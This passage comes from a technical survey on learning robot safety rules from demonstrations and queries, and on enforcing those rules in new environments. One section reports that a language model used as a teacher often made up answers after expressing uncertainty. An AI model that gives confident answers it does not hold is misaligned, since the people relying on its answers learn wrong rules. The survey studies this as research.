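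In simulation, the researchers compared this method with random questions and with extra demonstrations, using 200 randomly drawn rules for each number of questions from one to six. Chosen questions gave beliefs closest to the true rule. Extra demonstrations left the learner about as confident as chosen questions did, but less accurate. The researchers suggest that repeated, similar demonstrations raise the probability of an overly strict formula. For example, ten more runs over dry floor would raise the probability of "never enter water".

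They also ran a study in which 27 people each taught a robot to set a table by giving two demonstrations and answering three of the robot's questions. Every robot then set the table correctly in all its test runs. But the true formula was the most probable one for only 14 of the 21 people who taught one task, and for two of the six who taught the other. A minimum-regret policy tries to satisfy many candidate formulas at once, so it can behave correctly even when a wrong formula is still the most probable. The correct test runs are therefore weaker support for reusing the learned rule on another task, where the difference between the wrong formula and the true one may matter.

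A robot can break a safety rule by performing a run to ask whether it is allowed. If it enters the water to find out whether it may, it has a 20% chance of breaking the true rule. It should instead describe the run or show it in simulation.

In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), a robot asks only questions that bear on its task. It has to turn off a switch, but every route there dirties a carpet, moves a box or opens a door, and the robot has not been told whether these changes are allowed. It treats every unclear change as forbidden, finds that no route is left, and then asks as few questions as it can, on average, to find a permitted route or prove that none exists.

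Asking first about the likeliest route isn't always best. In one of their examples, two routes both require change 1, which is allowed with probability 0.5. One route also requires change 2 and the other change 3, each allowed with probability 0.6. If the robot asks about change 1 first, half the time a single "no" ends the search. Otherwise it asks about change 2 and, if that is forbidden, about change 3. The expected number of questions is

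1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

Starting with change 2, because it is likelier to be allowed, takes 2.24 questions on average.

A designer can use the same approach with candidate automata by enforcing all of them and asking a person only if that blocks the task. On a map without water, the robot would never need to find out which of its two rules is right. A method that chooses questions by how much the answers would reveal about the rule might still ask which one is right.

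### Uncertainty about the rule and chance in the world

The 0.2 in this example expresses uncertainty about the rule, whereas a 0.2 chance of slipping expresses uncertainty about the environment. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers environment outcomes with known probabilities and outcomes with no assigned probabilities, but it takes the formula as given. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also takes the formula as given and treats the environment's transition probabilities as uncertain.

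Suppose the robot crosses the water ten times. If the rule is known and each crossing has an independent 20% chance of a slip that breaks it, the robot will break the rule at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, but almost never on all ten crossings. If the robot never slips but there is a 20% chance that the rule forbids crossing, there is a 20% chance that all ten crossings are violations and an 80% chance that none are. The expected number of violations is two in both cases, but if the belief about the rule is wrong, the violations recur on every run and in every building where a designer reuses that belief.

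A robot can estimate how often it slips by counting its slips. But it can cross the water a thousand times without learning whether people allow the crossing, unless someone objects.

### Why the prior matters

A candidate rule with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any Bayesian update. If people meant "a wet robot must stay out of J" and nobody put that rule on the list of candidates, feedback can't add it. In that case, even enforcing every candidate at once doesn't guarantee that the robot follows the true rule.

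*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability that an action causes harm when the correct theory of the world, including what counts as harm, is unknown. The method ranks theories from most to least probable, given current evidence, and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. A guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm predicted by any remaining theory and rejects the action if it exceeds a threshold. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped.

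In the robot example, with 0.8 and 0.2 as the prior, "never enter water" stays in the set when α is at most 0.2. For the guarantee to hold with δ = 0.05 even if that is the true rule, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The guardrail then checks the first move against both candidate rules and blocks it. If the true rule had a prior probability of zero, no positive α would be small enough.

The bound can also be very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it on an agent that chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, where any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. The researchers list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

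The prior also affects the choice among candidates on the list. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) inferred formulas from the same demonstrations under different priors. In a simulated task with four places to visit in a fixed order, a prior that favoured long chains of ordering constraints did better when there were few demonstrations, but it still hadn't recovered the exact rule after 30, while another prior eventually did. Given all 71 demonstrations of setting a table, the long-chain prior produced a top formula that required the fork to go down before the spoon, which was a habit in 67 of the demonstrations and not a rule. Shah and colleagues say that such extra constraints don't cause incorrect behaviour. This is reasonable for a robot that can choose any order, but a shield that enforces such a constraint may prevent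 a task from being completed.

Assumptions about how people produce feedback can outweigh the prior. In the likelihood that Shah and colleagues favour, each extra clause in a formula doubles its odds every time a demonstration satisfies the whole formula. For example, "dry before charging, and never enter water" has one more clause than "dry before charging". If the stricter formula starts at odds of 1 to 4 against the simpler one, the two are level after two runs over dry floor, and after five runs the stricter one has a weight of 8/9. But if no useful route in the building crossed water, those runs gave no evidence that entering water is forbidden. Shah and colleagues' alternative likelihood does not depend on the number of clauses, and would have left the odds at 1 to 4.

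A designer can check whether the choice of prior and likelihood matters by repeating the calculation with others. With V = 1,000 and K = 100, a robot that can't ask should go through the water only if the weight of "never enter water" is below 0.1. If some reasonable assumptions put that weight above 0.1 and others put it below, the feedback isn't enough to determine what the robot should do, and someone who knows what the rule is for has to decide.

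## Experiments on learning safety automata from people

A shield built from a learned automaton has the same mistakes as the automaton, so later enforcement depends on which mistakes each learning method tends to leave in it. Most of the teachers in these experiments are simulated. Either a program that already has the correct automaton answers the learner's questions, or the researchers supply the demonstrations themselves.

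### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

A learned rule is too narrow if it permits runs that people meant to forbid, and too broad if it forbids runs that people would accept. For the wet robot, "never step directly from water to the charger" is too narrow, because the robot can still go from water to the charger through J. "Never enter water" is too broad if people only wanted the robot to dry off before charging. One automaton can be too narrow in some states and too broad in others.

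If a rule is too broad, the shield overrides harmless actions or blocks tasks until someone complains. An overly narrow rule is harder to detect because the shield doesn't log the violations it misses. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 10 out of 1,000 test runs break the true rule, an automaton that forbids nothing still classifies 99% of the runs correctly.

### Two demonstrations of the wet robot

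The wet-robot rule comes from a 2021 experiment on an 8-by-8 grid with lava, water, dryers and chargers. At each step, wind pushes the agent down one cell with probability 1/32. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave their method, Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), two demonstrations from their own worked example. In one, the agent goes directly to a charger. In the other, it slips into water and detours to a dryer before heading for a charger.

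Nobody tells DISS which runs are acceptable, so it guesses labels for runs that the agent could have made:

1. Choose a small automaton that agrees with the labels guessed so far.
2. Compute how an agent pursuing that automaton's task would probably behave, and how surprising the demonstrations would then be.
3. Find a run whose label, if flipped, would make the demonstrations less surprising. Add it to the examples with the flipped label.
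4. Repeat, and keep the automaton with the lowest energy, which is its size in bits plus the surprise (the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' probability).

For example, if the current guess is "avoid lava and reach a charger", the detour to the dryer is surprising because a shorter route was open. DISS labels the shorter route unacceptable, and the next automaton has to reject it.

When the researchers supplied the lava and charging requirements in advance, DISS needed only one unfinished demonstration and fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton. Without those requirements, it used both demonstrations and took about 15 rounds to infer that touching lava is a permanent failure. In both cases it learned that a wet agent must dry off before charging.

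The learned automata still differed from the true one, mainly over what the agent may do after visiting one of the coloured tiles. On that grid, with a planning horizon of 15 steps, reaching this tile effectively ended the run, so several rules about what the agent may do next explained the demonstrations equally well. Those rules would not be equivalent on a longer task. If the tile were a charger, for example, a robot that charges, gets wet and charges again would depend on a part of the automaton that the demonstrations did not determine. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also note that a learner cannot infer a rule about avoiding a hazard from a workspace without that hazard, unless it has other information.

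Some errors come from data preparation. The researchers removed blank tiles from the examples and merged consecutive tiles of the same colour, which favours automata that don't count steps. This suits the wet-robot rule, but the learner could not distinguish "stay at the dryer for three steps" from "visit the dryer". A shield built from the second rule would release the robot too early.

In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022), Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues repeated the experiment from a year earlier with several small automata in place of one large one. A run is acceptable only if every automaton accepts it. This version recovered the task exactly, while the earlier single automaton had allowed a visit that the task forbids. The search guessed fewer than 60 labels and took about as long as before.

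The demonstrated task was the same, so the too-narrow rule probably came from how the learner measured simplicity. Independent prohibitions that are short to write as separate automata can be long to write as a single automaton. In another of Lauffer and colleagues' examples, a single automaton needs nine states to track a task's two ordering requirements. Separate automata are also easier for a person to check before a designer combines them in the product.

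### Asking about runs and comparing them

Demonstrations can leave it unclear whether a run is acceptable because nobody happened to demonstrate it. An active learner can choose which runs to query. The classic algorithm is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. A teacher answers its membership queries, about whether a particular run is acceptable, and its equivalence queries, about whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a run that it classifies incorrectly.

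*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites studies showing that people are relatively bad at labelling single runs and better at saying which of two they prefer. The paper's method uses both kinds of question. It assumes that a teacher never prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one. The answer "A is better than B" therefore eliminates only the automata that accept B and reject A, so a comparison usually reveals less than a label.

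Shah and colleagues tested the method on the drying rule, again with the lava and charging requirements known in advance. The teacher was a program with the correct automaton and a random ranking of runs, in which about one comparison in ten had no answer. L\* needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. When a membership query was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison, the new method used fewer than 11 membership queries but more queries in total. On average, it made about two extra comparisons for each membership query it avoided.

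The trade-off between membership queries and comparisons was much worse for a benchmark rule that forbids more than two zeros in a row. At the highest penalty for membership queries, the method used 6.8 of them on average instead of 16.6, but it also needed 84 comparisons, which is more than most people would answer to teach such a short rule.

The method can also recover from some wrong answers by finding sets of answers that no automaton could satisfy together, dropping them and asking more questions. In a test on another benchmark, the learner needed more queries to find the correct rule when the error rate was higher. The method can recover only when the wrong answers contradict others. If a teacher mistakenly believes that a damp robot may charge and answers consistently with that belief, the learner learns a rule that is too narrow.

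Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) dropped membership queries in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*. Their algorithm, REMAP, compares runs in pairs, groups those that must have the same value, and builds an automaton from the groups. They tested it on 14 simulated tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail, with a program that answered consistently as the teacher. The tasks were reward machines, which are automata that give rewards as the agent completes each stage, but the same algorithm could learn a rule that classifies runs as safe or unsafe.

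REMAP always found the correct automaton, as a proof guarantees, when the teacher could check each proposed automaton exactly against the true one and give the correct value for any run the proposed automaton got wrong. REMAP asked the teacher to compare two runs about 0.21 × N ln N times, where N is the number of distinct runs in the learner's table. For 1,000 runs, that is about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L\* would use 1,000 membership queries.

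A person can't compare an automaton exactly with an intention that nobody has written down. In a more realistic version of REMAP, the teacher instead checks a random sample of runs. For the k-th proposed automaton, the sample must contain at least

(1/ε) · (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

runs. With probability at least 1 − d, the final automaton then misjudges no more than a share ε of runs drawn from the same distribution. For ε = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first proposal requires 369 checks and the fifth requires 647. Hsiung and colleagues ran this version 100 times on each task. The share of perfectly learned automata approached 100% as the sample grew.

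This guarantee doesn't carry over to a new map, because the map changes which runs are common. Suppose an automaton misclassifies 1% of the sampled runs, and all of the misclassified runs pass through a flooded room. In a building where the only route to the charger crosses such a room, it could misclassify every run that completes the task.

### A language model as the teacher

*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) combined the two DISS demonstrations with a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which answered up to 32 membership queries in each round. The researchers described the task to the model in ordinary language, but in half of the set-ups they left out the drying rule, so the learner had to infer it from the demonstrations.

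Without the model, the search never found an automaton with energy as low as the true automaton's in the rounds allowed. More questions generally led to lower energy, and many runs found the true automaton. Even when the description included every rule, the search still needed 5 to 15 rounds with the demonstrations. Energy is an indirect measure of accuracy, since two automata can explain the demonstrations equally well on one grid but differ on what counts as a violation on another.

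The researchers found that the model often made up an answer after expressing uncertainty in its reasoning. Letting it reply "unsure" improved the results, but the learner then needed a way to handle that reply. The version based on L\* counted "unsure" as "no", which tends to make the rule too broad. The other version skipped the question and chose the smallest automaton that fitted the remaining answers. It did at least as well as the L\* version, and its advantage was clearest when the description was incomplete or the model couldn't reply "unsure".

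A published transcript shows how such a teacher can produce a rule that is too narrow. In each of seven answers, the model cites only one requirement. One broken requirement is enough to reject a run, but the model also accepts four runs based on a single requirement, for example because they contain a charger or avoid lava. The same reasoning would accept a run in which the robot goes from water to a charger without drying.

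Mixtral is weak by 2026 standards, so its mistakes are poor evidence of how often a current model would err. But a better model would still have to guess a local rule that nobody had written down.

### Building in a safety property that is already known

Later work has paid more attention to faulty data and guarantees. For example, Fahim and colleagues (2026) developed a method for demonstrations with wrong truth values. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) prevent the learner from contradicting a safety property an engineer has supplied.

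Their learner produces a probabilistic automaton, whose transition probabilities show which acceptable behaviour people demonstrate most often. The learner first builds a tree of all the demonstrations and counts how often each branch occurs. It then merges states with similar continuations and turns the counts into probabilities. Merging lets the automaton accept runs that nobody demonstrated, including unsafe ones.

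Suppose the demonstrations contain the sequences "charger" and "water, dryer, charger". If the learner merges the starting state with the state reached after water, the learned automaton also accepts "water, charger". Watanabe and colleagues prevent this by tagging each state with the current state of the engineer's safety automaton and merging only states with the same tag. The starting state is tagged "dry" and the state after water is tagged "wet", so they stay separate. If no demonstration violates the engineer's safety automaton, the learned automaton provably accepts no run that violates it.

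A designer could instead learn from the demonstrations first and remove the unsafe runs afterwards. This is equally safe, but removing transitions means rescaling the probabilities of those that remain, which can distort the preferences shown in the demonstrations.

In one simulated test, an underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order while avoiding coral. The researchers drew 1,000 demonstrations from a known automaton. The basic merging algorithm, without the safety restriction, recovered the automaton's structure exactly and its probabilities to within 0.02. So the algorithm works with plenty of clean data, but 1,000 demonstrations is far more than most people would give.

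The proof covers only the property that the engineer already had, which a shield could enforce without any learning. It doesn't cover prohibitions that appear only in the demonstrations. The learned automaton also accepts only runs with a probability above zero, so it can forbid acceptable behaviour that was absent from the data. Watanabe and colleagues note that their automata stay small because demonstrations reflect physical constraints. This dependence on physical constraints is a drawback when the map changes. If every path to the charger in the old building passed a dryer, the automaton might require even a dry robot to visit one.

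### Labels that never occurred in training

The wet robot's automaton has no entries for labels with more than one proposition. With ten propositions, 1,013 of the 1,024 possible labels contain at least two. In the DISS and L\*LM grids, each tile has a single colour, so the training data cannot include examples of two propositions being true at once. Automata written by hand can also fail to handle these labels correctly. Hsiung and colleagues found that the existing machines for six of their tasks specified two different transitions when two propositions were true together, and had to add states to resolve the conflict.

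Learners fill such gaps with a default. DISS uses an "ignore" default, so the automaton stays in its current state when a transition is missing. Its size measure counts only transitions that change the state, so its preference for small automata also favours ignoring a label. Watanabe and colleagues use a "reject" default, so their automaton rejects a run if it has no transition for one of the run's labels.

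Two changes to the five-cell map show the difference. In the first, the charger floods, so its label becomes {water, charger}. In the second, someone removes the dryer and installs a charger that dries the robot before switching on the current, so the charger's label becomes {dryer, charger}.

| New label at C | "Ignore" default | "Reject" default |
|---|---|---|
| {water, charger} | permits a wet robot to charge in standing water | blocks the charger, as people would want |
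| {dryer, charger} | permits the task, but still records the robot as wet afterwards | blocks a task that people would accept |

Under "ignore", the shield no longer keeps a wet robot out of C after the flood. It did so when the label was {charger}, but the automaton has no entry for {water, charger}, so it stays in "wet" and the robot can enter in three moves. After the second change, if the building has an ordinary charger elsewhere, the shield will also keep the robot away from it later, even though the robot is now dry.

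"Reject" is the better default for a safety rule because its mistakes block tasks, which a person can then review. A designer can find many of these mistakes before the robot moves by listing every pair of automaton state and label that could occur on the new map but never occurred in training. On each of these two maps, the list contains one new label, and a person can specify what should happen when the robot encounters it.

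The designer can settle some cases by reading the propositions one at a time, in every order. For a wet robot at the flooded charger, both orders end in "violated". For a wet robot at the combined unit, "dryer, charger" is acceptable but "charger, dryer" is a violation, so the designer has to find out which comes first. Keeping both readings as weighted candidate rules would only postpone this.

Neither default helps with a hazard that isn't among the propositions. If the new building has a gas leak and the labelling function has no proposition for gas, the automaton reads the cell as if the leak weren't there.

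### What simulated teachers cannot show

A program that has the correct automaton can answer questions about any run, but a person who taught the wet-robot rule may never have considered a flooded charger, and may change their answer after learning why the question matters. Simulations that use such a program in place of a person therefore can't measure how often people lack a settled rule for the learner to find.

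The simulated ranking in the main experiment also never puts an unacceptable run above an acceptable one, though this is likely to happen in practice. Suppose run A skips the dryer and charges the robot, while run B obeys the rule and leaves the battery flat. A busy person might prefer A. Under Shah and colleagues' assumption, this answer eliminates every automaton that accepts B and rejects A, including the correct safety rule.

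Random errors are easier to correct than misunderstandings. If a teacher answers wrongly 10% of the time, independently each time, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If the teacher thinks "wet" means "dripping", asking again produces the same wrong answer. The table-setting study described earlier is a rare test with real participants, but it tested the robots only on the task people had taught them. To measure the errors a shield would inherit, researchers would need to have people teach a rule in one building and then judge runs in another, and to count missed violations separately from wrongly forbidden runs.

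## Experiments on carrying learned constraints into new environments

Cho and colleagues' experiments with ILCL provide the most direct evidence on whether a learned rule still works in a new environment. ILCL, which they used to teach a robot arm to insert a peg, learns a formula from demonstrations and trains a new policy under that formula in each new environment. The experiments therefore test whether the rule transfers, but not whether a shield could enforce it.

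### How ILCL finds a rule

Demonstrations show only acceptable runs, so ILCL generates its own examples of what the demonstrators avoided. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible. If the policy finds a better-paid route than the demonstrators took, a rule probably stood in their way. The method alternates between training policies and searching for formulas:

1. Train a policy to maximise its reward within the current formula (at first there is none), and collect runs that comply with it.
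2. Search for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many of the collected runs as possible violate.
3. Repeat with the new formula, keeping the runs from earlier rounds.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, choose the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrators.

Suppose every demonstration on the five-cell map follows S–W–J–D–J–C, and the first policy takes the short route, S–W–J–C. The formula "eventually visit the dryer" separates the demonstrations from the short route, but a policy trained under it can charge while wet and visit the dryer afterwards. The next formula must also reject that run, and "never charge before visiting a dryer" does. This rule is too broad because it also applies to a robot that has stayed dry, but no demonstration contradicts it.

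The search uses a genetic algorithm. Each formula is a tree, with operators such as "always" and "until" at its branches and comparisons such as "distance to red > θ" at its leaves. The algorithm keeps the best trees, swaps parts between them, inserts or removes nodes, and fits the thresholds θ numerically. A formula's score is the share of collected runs it rejects, minus a penalty for size. If the formula rejects any demonstration, the share counts as zero, so one faulty demonstration can eliminate the true rule.

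To train a policy, ILCL turns the formula into an automaton and forms the product with the environment. The policy then maximises the total over all steps of

reward − λ · (cost − d),

where the cost measures whether and how badly a run breaks the formula, d is a small tolerance, and training adjusts the weight λ to bring the cost down to d. Because the cost is known only when a run ends, ILCL spreads it over all the steps. A robot that charges while wet is penalised for stepping into the water as well as for stepping into the charger, whereas a shield would block only the last move. The penalty also leaves every action available, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

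### Results in the new environments

Cho and colleagues tested four rules in simulation:

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Workspace 1.5 times larger, with regions of different number, size and position |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | As above |
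| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points and not before | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
| Peg insertion | After tilting the peg, keep it in contact with the hole and the gripper | 100 | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° either way, instead of by at most 10° |

They repeated the learning with 10 random seeds for navigation and five for the other tasks. For each learned rule, they trained a policy in 10 new environments for navigation, or four for wiping and peg insertion, and ran each policy 1,000 times.

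The comparison included five other methods, three that learn a constraint on single states and actions and two that learn a layered reward. In the new environments, these methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one reward-learning method on the wiping task. That method often got stuck at the starting point, and a roller that hardly moves is unlikely to break the rule, so its lower violation rate is weak evidence that the rule transferred.

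ILCL had the lowest violation rates, but they were far from zero. Its rate reached 32.5% on the first navigation rule, even in the training environments, and 63.3% on peg insertion in new environments. Cho and colleagues say this is because a run counts as a violation if it breaks the rule at any step, however slightly, and because the penalty method lets the policy trade some compliance for reward. The average severity of the peg violations was low. That is reassuring when a peg briefly loses contact, but much less so when charging wet even once could start a fire.

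A further measurement helps to separate errors in the rule from weak enforcement. The researchers took one example of each learned formula and scored 1,000 runs that satisfied it. Of these runs, 1.3% broke the first navigation rule, 18.5% broke the second, none broke the wiping rule, and 11.2% broke the peg rule. Suppose the peg figure held for all the learned peg formulas, and let x be the share of peg runs that satisfied the learned formula. Even if every other run broke the true rule,

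0.633 ≤ 0.112x + (1 − x),

so x is at most 0.41. At least 59% of the peg runs would then have broken the learned formula itself. On this rough estimate, most of the violations came from weak enforcement and not from a wrong formula.

A shield would not necessarily have cut the rate to 11.2%. That figure comes from a single example, and a policy trained under a shield would produce different runs. If the learned formula allowed a violation of the true rule that increased reward, the policy might learn to commit it every time.

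### What the robot trials add

As in simulation, the real arm needed a newly trained policy for each hole angle. The robot located the gripper, hole and peg using printed markers, which made the labels more reliable than they would be in most buildings.

The choice of measurements also made transfer easier. The experiments measured the peg's position and tilt relative to the hole, so "keep the peg within this distance of the hole" means the same at every angle. The navigation rules likewise used the distance to the nearest red region instead of map coordinates. But the competing methods received the same rule-related measurements and still failed to transfer, so a method needs to represent the order of events as well as use good measurements.

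Building a shield for the peg task would be much harder than training a policy. A shield needs a model of the dynamics, whereas ILCL learns by trial and error without one. The peg task has 22 state variables, and dividing each into ten intervals would give 10²² cells before counting the automaton's states.

### A learned formula that differs at the first step

The first navigation rule shows how a formula can look right, score well and still fail on a particular new task. With □ for "always" and U for "until", the two versions are:

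- True: □(far from red) ∧ (far from blue U at green)
- Learned: (□(far from red) ∧ far from blue) U at green

The learned rule's thresholds are close to those in the true rule. "Far from red" means a distance above 0.2 in the true rule and above 0.205 in the learned one. For blue, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.267 respectively. "At green" means within 0.08 in the true rule and within 0.081 in the learned one. The only other difference between the two rules is the position of the brackets.

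A formula "A U B" holds if B is true at some step and A is true at every earlier step. Let k be the first step at which the agent is at green, counting the starting state as step 0.

- If k is 1 or more, the learned formula requires "always far from red" to hold at step 0. This covers the whole run, including the steps after green. It also requires the agent to stay far from blue until step k. The true formula requires exactly the same.
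- If k is 0, there are no earlier steps, so the learned formula is satisfied whatever the agent does next. The true formula still forbids red for the rest of the run.
- If the agent never reaches green, both formulas are violated.

Apart from the thresholds, the formulas therefore disagree only when the run starts at green. This may never happen during learning, but it could easily happen on a new task, for example if a robot finishes one delivery at green and begins its next one there. The automaton would read "green", enter a state from which no violation is possible, and let the robot drive through red. A designer can catch this by checking which actions the shield blocks from each likely starting state.

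More data from runs that start elsewhere would not reveal the error. ILCL's preference for small formulas doesn't help either, because both formulas' trees have six nodes. The search also requires every node below the top of a tree to have a temporal operator somewhere above it. Taken literally, this rule excludes the true formula, whose top node is "and".

Both formulas require the agent to reach green, so they contain a goal as well as a prohibition. No run could satisfy either formula in a building with no green region. Alpern and Schneider's split of a property into safety and liveness parts could be used to convert each formula to a safety automaton, which would remove the goal and keep the prohibitions.

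This conversion would leave nothing to enforce for two of the four rules. No finite run can violate "visit red, green and blue in that order", since the agent can always start the sequence later. The peg rule has the form "eventually, the peg is tilted and stays in contact from then on". If the peg loses contact, the robot could tilt it again and keep contact the next time, so no single loss of contact permanently violates the rule. Both rules are liveness properties, and without a deadline a shield built from either would block nothing. To enforce what the demonstrators presumably meant, a designer would have to rewrite the peg rule as "whenever the peg has been tilted, keep contact until it is inserted".

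### Learning one rule from several tasks

ILCL learned each rule from demonstrations of a single kind of task. If the same rule applies to several tasks, demonstrations of all of them can help distinguish the rule's restrictions from patterns specific to one task.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) describe an early version of this idea in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that the learner knows what each demonstrator was trying to minimise, such as travel time, and that the demonstrations are close to optimal. Any route that does much better on that measure while respecting the known limits must then break the unknown constraint. The method divides the space into cells, marks every cell on a demonstrated route as safe, and requires each of these better routes to contain at least one unsafe cell.

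Suppose a more efficient route passes through cells A and B, which the demonstrator avoided. At least one of them must be unsafe, but the data don't show which, so a cautious learner would forbid both. If a demonstration of another task goes through A, then A is safe and B must be unsafe. The learner can then narrow its rule to forbid only B, without asking anyone which cell is unsafe.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains why constraints learned from one task tend to be too broad. An exploring policy will visit many states that the demonstrator had no reason to visit. The learner looks for the constraint that best separates the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's, and the easiest way to do this is to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. The paper's method trains one policy for each task and chooses a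 single constraint for all of them. The constraint has to permit the demonstrations of every task, so each additional task can rule out some false prohibitions.

One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but received a penalty for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. The ten tasks each had a different combination of start and goal, and the demonstrations came from policies trained with the true constraint. From the demonstrations of a single task, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum also failed. The maximum, for example, keeps every false wall in any of the ten. When the learner used all the demonstrations together, it approximately recovered the maze.

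This is good evidence that variety reduces over-broad rules, but it isn't a test of transfer, because all ten tasks were used for learning. The learned constraint also depends on the robot's position, so it would be useless in a different maze.

Kim and colleagues prove two results about new tasks, both for a fixed environment in which only the reward changes. The first gives conditions for recovering the constraint exactly. The learner needs as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, and each of them must have been able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint. A grid of 100 cells with four actions would need 400 demonstrators.

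The second result needs no exact recovery. It assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and that the number of tasks K is at least a constant times

ln(|F|/δ) · (2T)² / ε²,

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, T is the length of a run, ε is the permitted error and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The average violation on new tasks then exceeds the demonstrators' by at most 3εT, plus an optimisation error. With 1,000 candidates, runs of ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 400,000 tasks, for an excess of up to three steps of violation per run. The maze needed only ten tasks, so the bound doesn't explain that success. It also covers only an average over similar tasks, and a new building may not resemble the earlier ones.

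Neither method, in the form tested, could learn the wet-robot rule. A demonstration along S–W–J–D–J–C passes through every cell of the map, so every cell must be safe. But the demonstrator did not take the shorter route S–W–J–C, so that route must contain an unsafe cell. No constraint on single cells fits both conclusions. Chou and colleagues say that their method extends to constraints on whole trajectories, which could remove the contradiction. ILCL's game is based on the method of Kim and colleagues, which was also one of the five methods that ILCL outperformed. Cho and colleagues attribute the high violation rates of Kim and colleagues' method to its inability to learn temporal structure.

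The two lines of work complement each other. ILCL could have learned from demonstrations of several tasks that a dry robot may charge directly, and the multi-task learner could have used an automaton as the memory it lacked.

### Skills that follow new rules without retraining

In another group of experiments, a person supplies the rule and the agent reuses skills it already has. These experiments show how well the agent can follow a rule its policy was not trained on.

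In *LTL-Transfer*, Liu, Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 50 tasks in a grid world based on the game Minecraft, then gave it new tasks written in temporal logic. Each learned skill is stored with the condition it maintains while running and the event that ends it. For a new task, the algorithm builds the automaton and removes every transition for which no skill is suitable. It then runs the suitable skill with the highest estimated chance of success. If that skill makes no progress, the algorithm tries the next, and it stops when none is left.

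Suppose the task is to collect wood, but only after collecting an axe. The agent's skill for fetching the axe may take it through a cell with wood, so the algorithm doesn't start, even if the map has a route to the axe that avoids wood. The agent lacks a skill that reliably follows such a route, so the algorithm's failure to start doesn't show that the rule makes the task impossible.

After the 50 training tasks, the agent completed more than 90% of 100 difficult new tasks and all of 300 simpler ones, and never violated a specification. When it failed, it either refused the task or stopped early. A neural network trained on the same tasks violated specifications about as often as an agent acting at random. When Liu and colleagues raised the probability of slipping from 0 to 0.4, their agent's success rate fell by only 3%. A four-legged robot that had learned navigation skills from 20 training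 tasks completed all 50 new tasks they gave it. These tests changed only the task. The maps stayed the same, and the algorithm had estimated each skill's chance of success from trial runs on them.

*Comp-LTL* (Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy, 2024) is closer to a shield because it plans on a model of the new map. It trains each policy to reach one simple goal, such as something blue or something square, while entering as few other labelled regions as possible. For a new task, the planner builds a graph of the map's regions, forms its product with the task's automaton, and searches for a sequence of policies that leads to acceptance.

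The planner has to predict where each policy will take the agent. If several blue regions are equally close, it can't predict which one the "blue" policy will reach, so it removes that option. This supports a proof that any plan it finds satisfies the specification, provided the trained policies behave as the model assumes. However, the planner may find no plan for a task the agent could have done.

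In a simulated grid world, *Comp-LTL* took between 0.03 and 0.06 seconds to plan for a new formula, while retraining a policy with a reward machine took between 22 minutes and 8.5 hours. One of the four test formulas required the agent to reach something blue and never touch a square. *Comp-LTL* satisfied it, but the retrained policy violated it by collecting a blue square. Bergeron and colleagues report that *Comp-LTL* satisfied all four formulas without touching any unnecessary object, but four formulas are too few to estimate a violation rate.

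*One Subgoal at a Time* has much better statistics but a weaker guarantee. Its policy learns to reach one set of labels while avoiding another, with the labelled regions placed at random, so the tests change the layout as well as the formula. The tests covered 16 complex formulas in groups of four, with 500 runs per formula. In each group, the policy averaged between 95% and 99% success and at most 1% violations. The competing methods averaged between 12% and 94% success.

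All 16 formulas could be satisfied. Violations became more common in longer runs. The researchers ran tasks with no end for ten times the training length, and in the environment with continuous motion, the agent violated prohibitions in 3% to 7% of these runs. Two competing methods did so in 13% to 40%. The method trains the policy to respect prohibitions with a penalty whose weight depends on the state, but nothing blocks a bad action at runtime. A low violation rate per run may be acceptable for a short task, but not for a robot that works all day.

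### Carrying over habits instead of rules

An agent can also carry safe behavior from one task to the next. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) compares this to parents gradually exposing children to risks. An engineer writes a series of automata, and the agent receives a penalty whenever it enters a state from which the current automaton can no longer accept. In a Minecraft-like world, the first automaton forbids all contact with lava. A later one permits contact once the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it can build a bridge.

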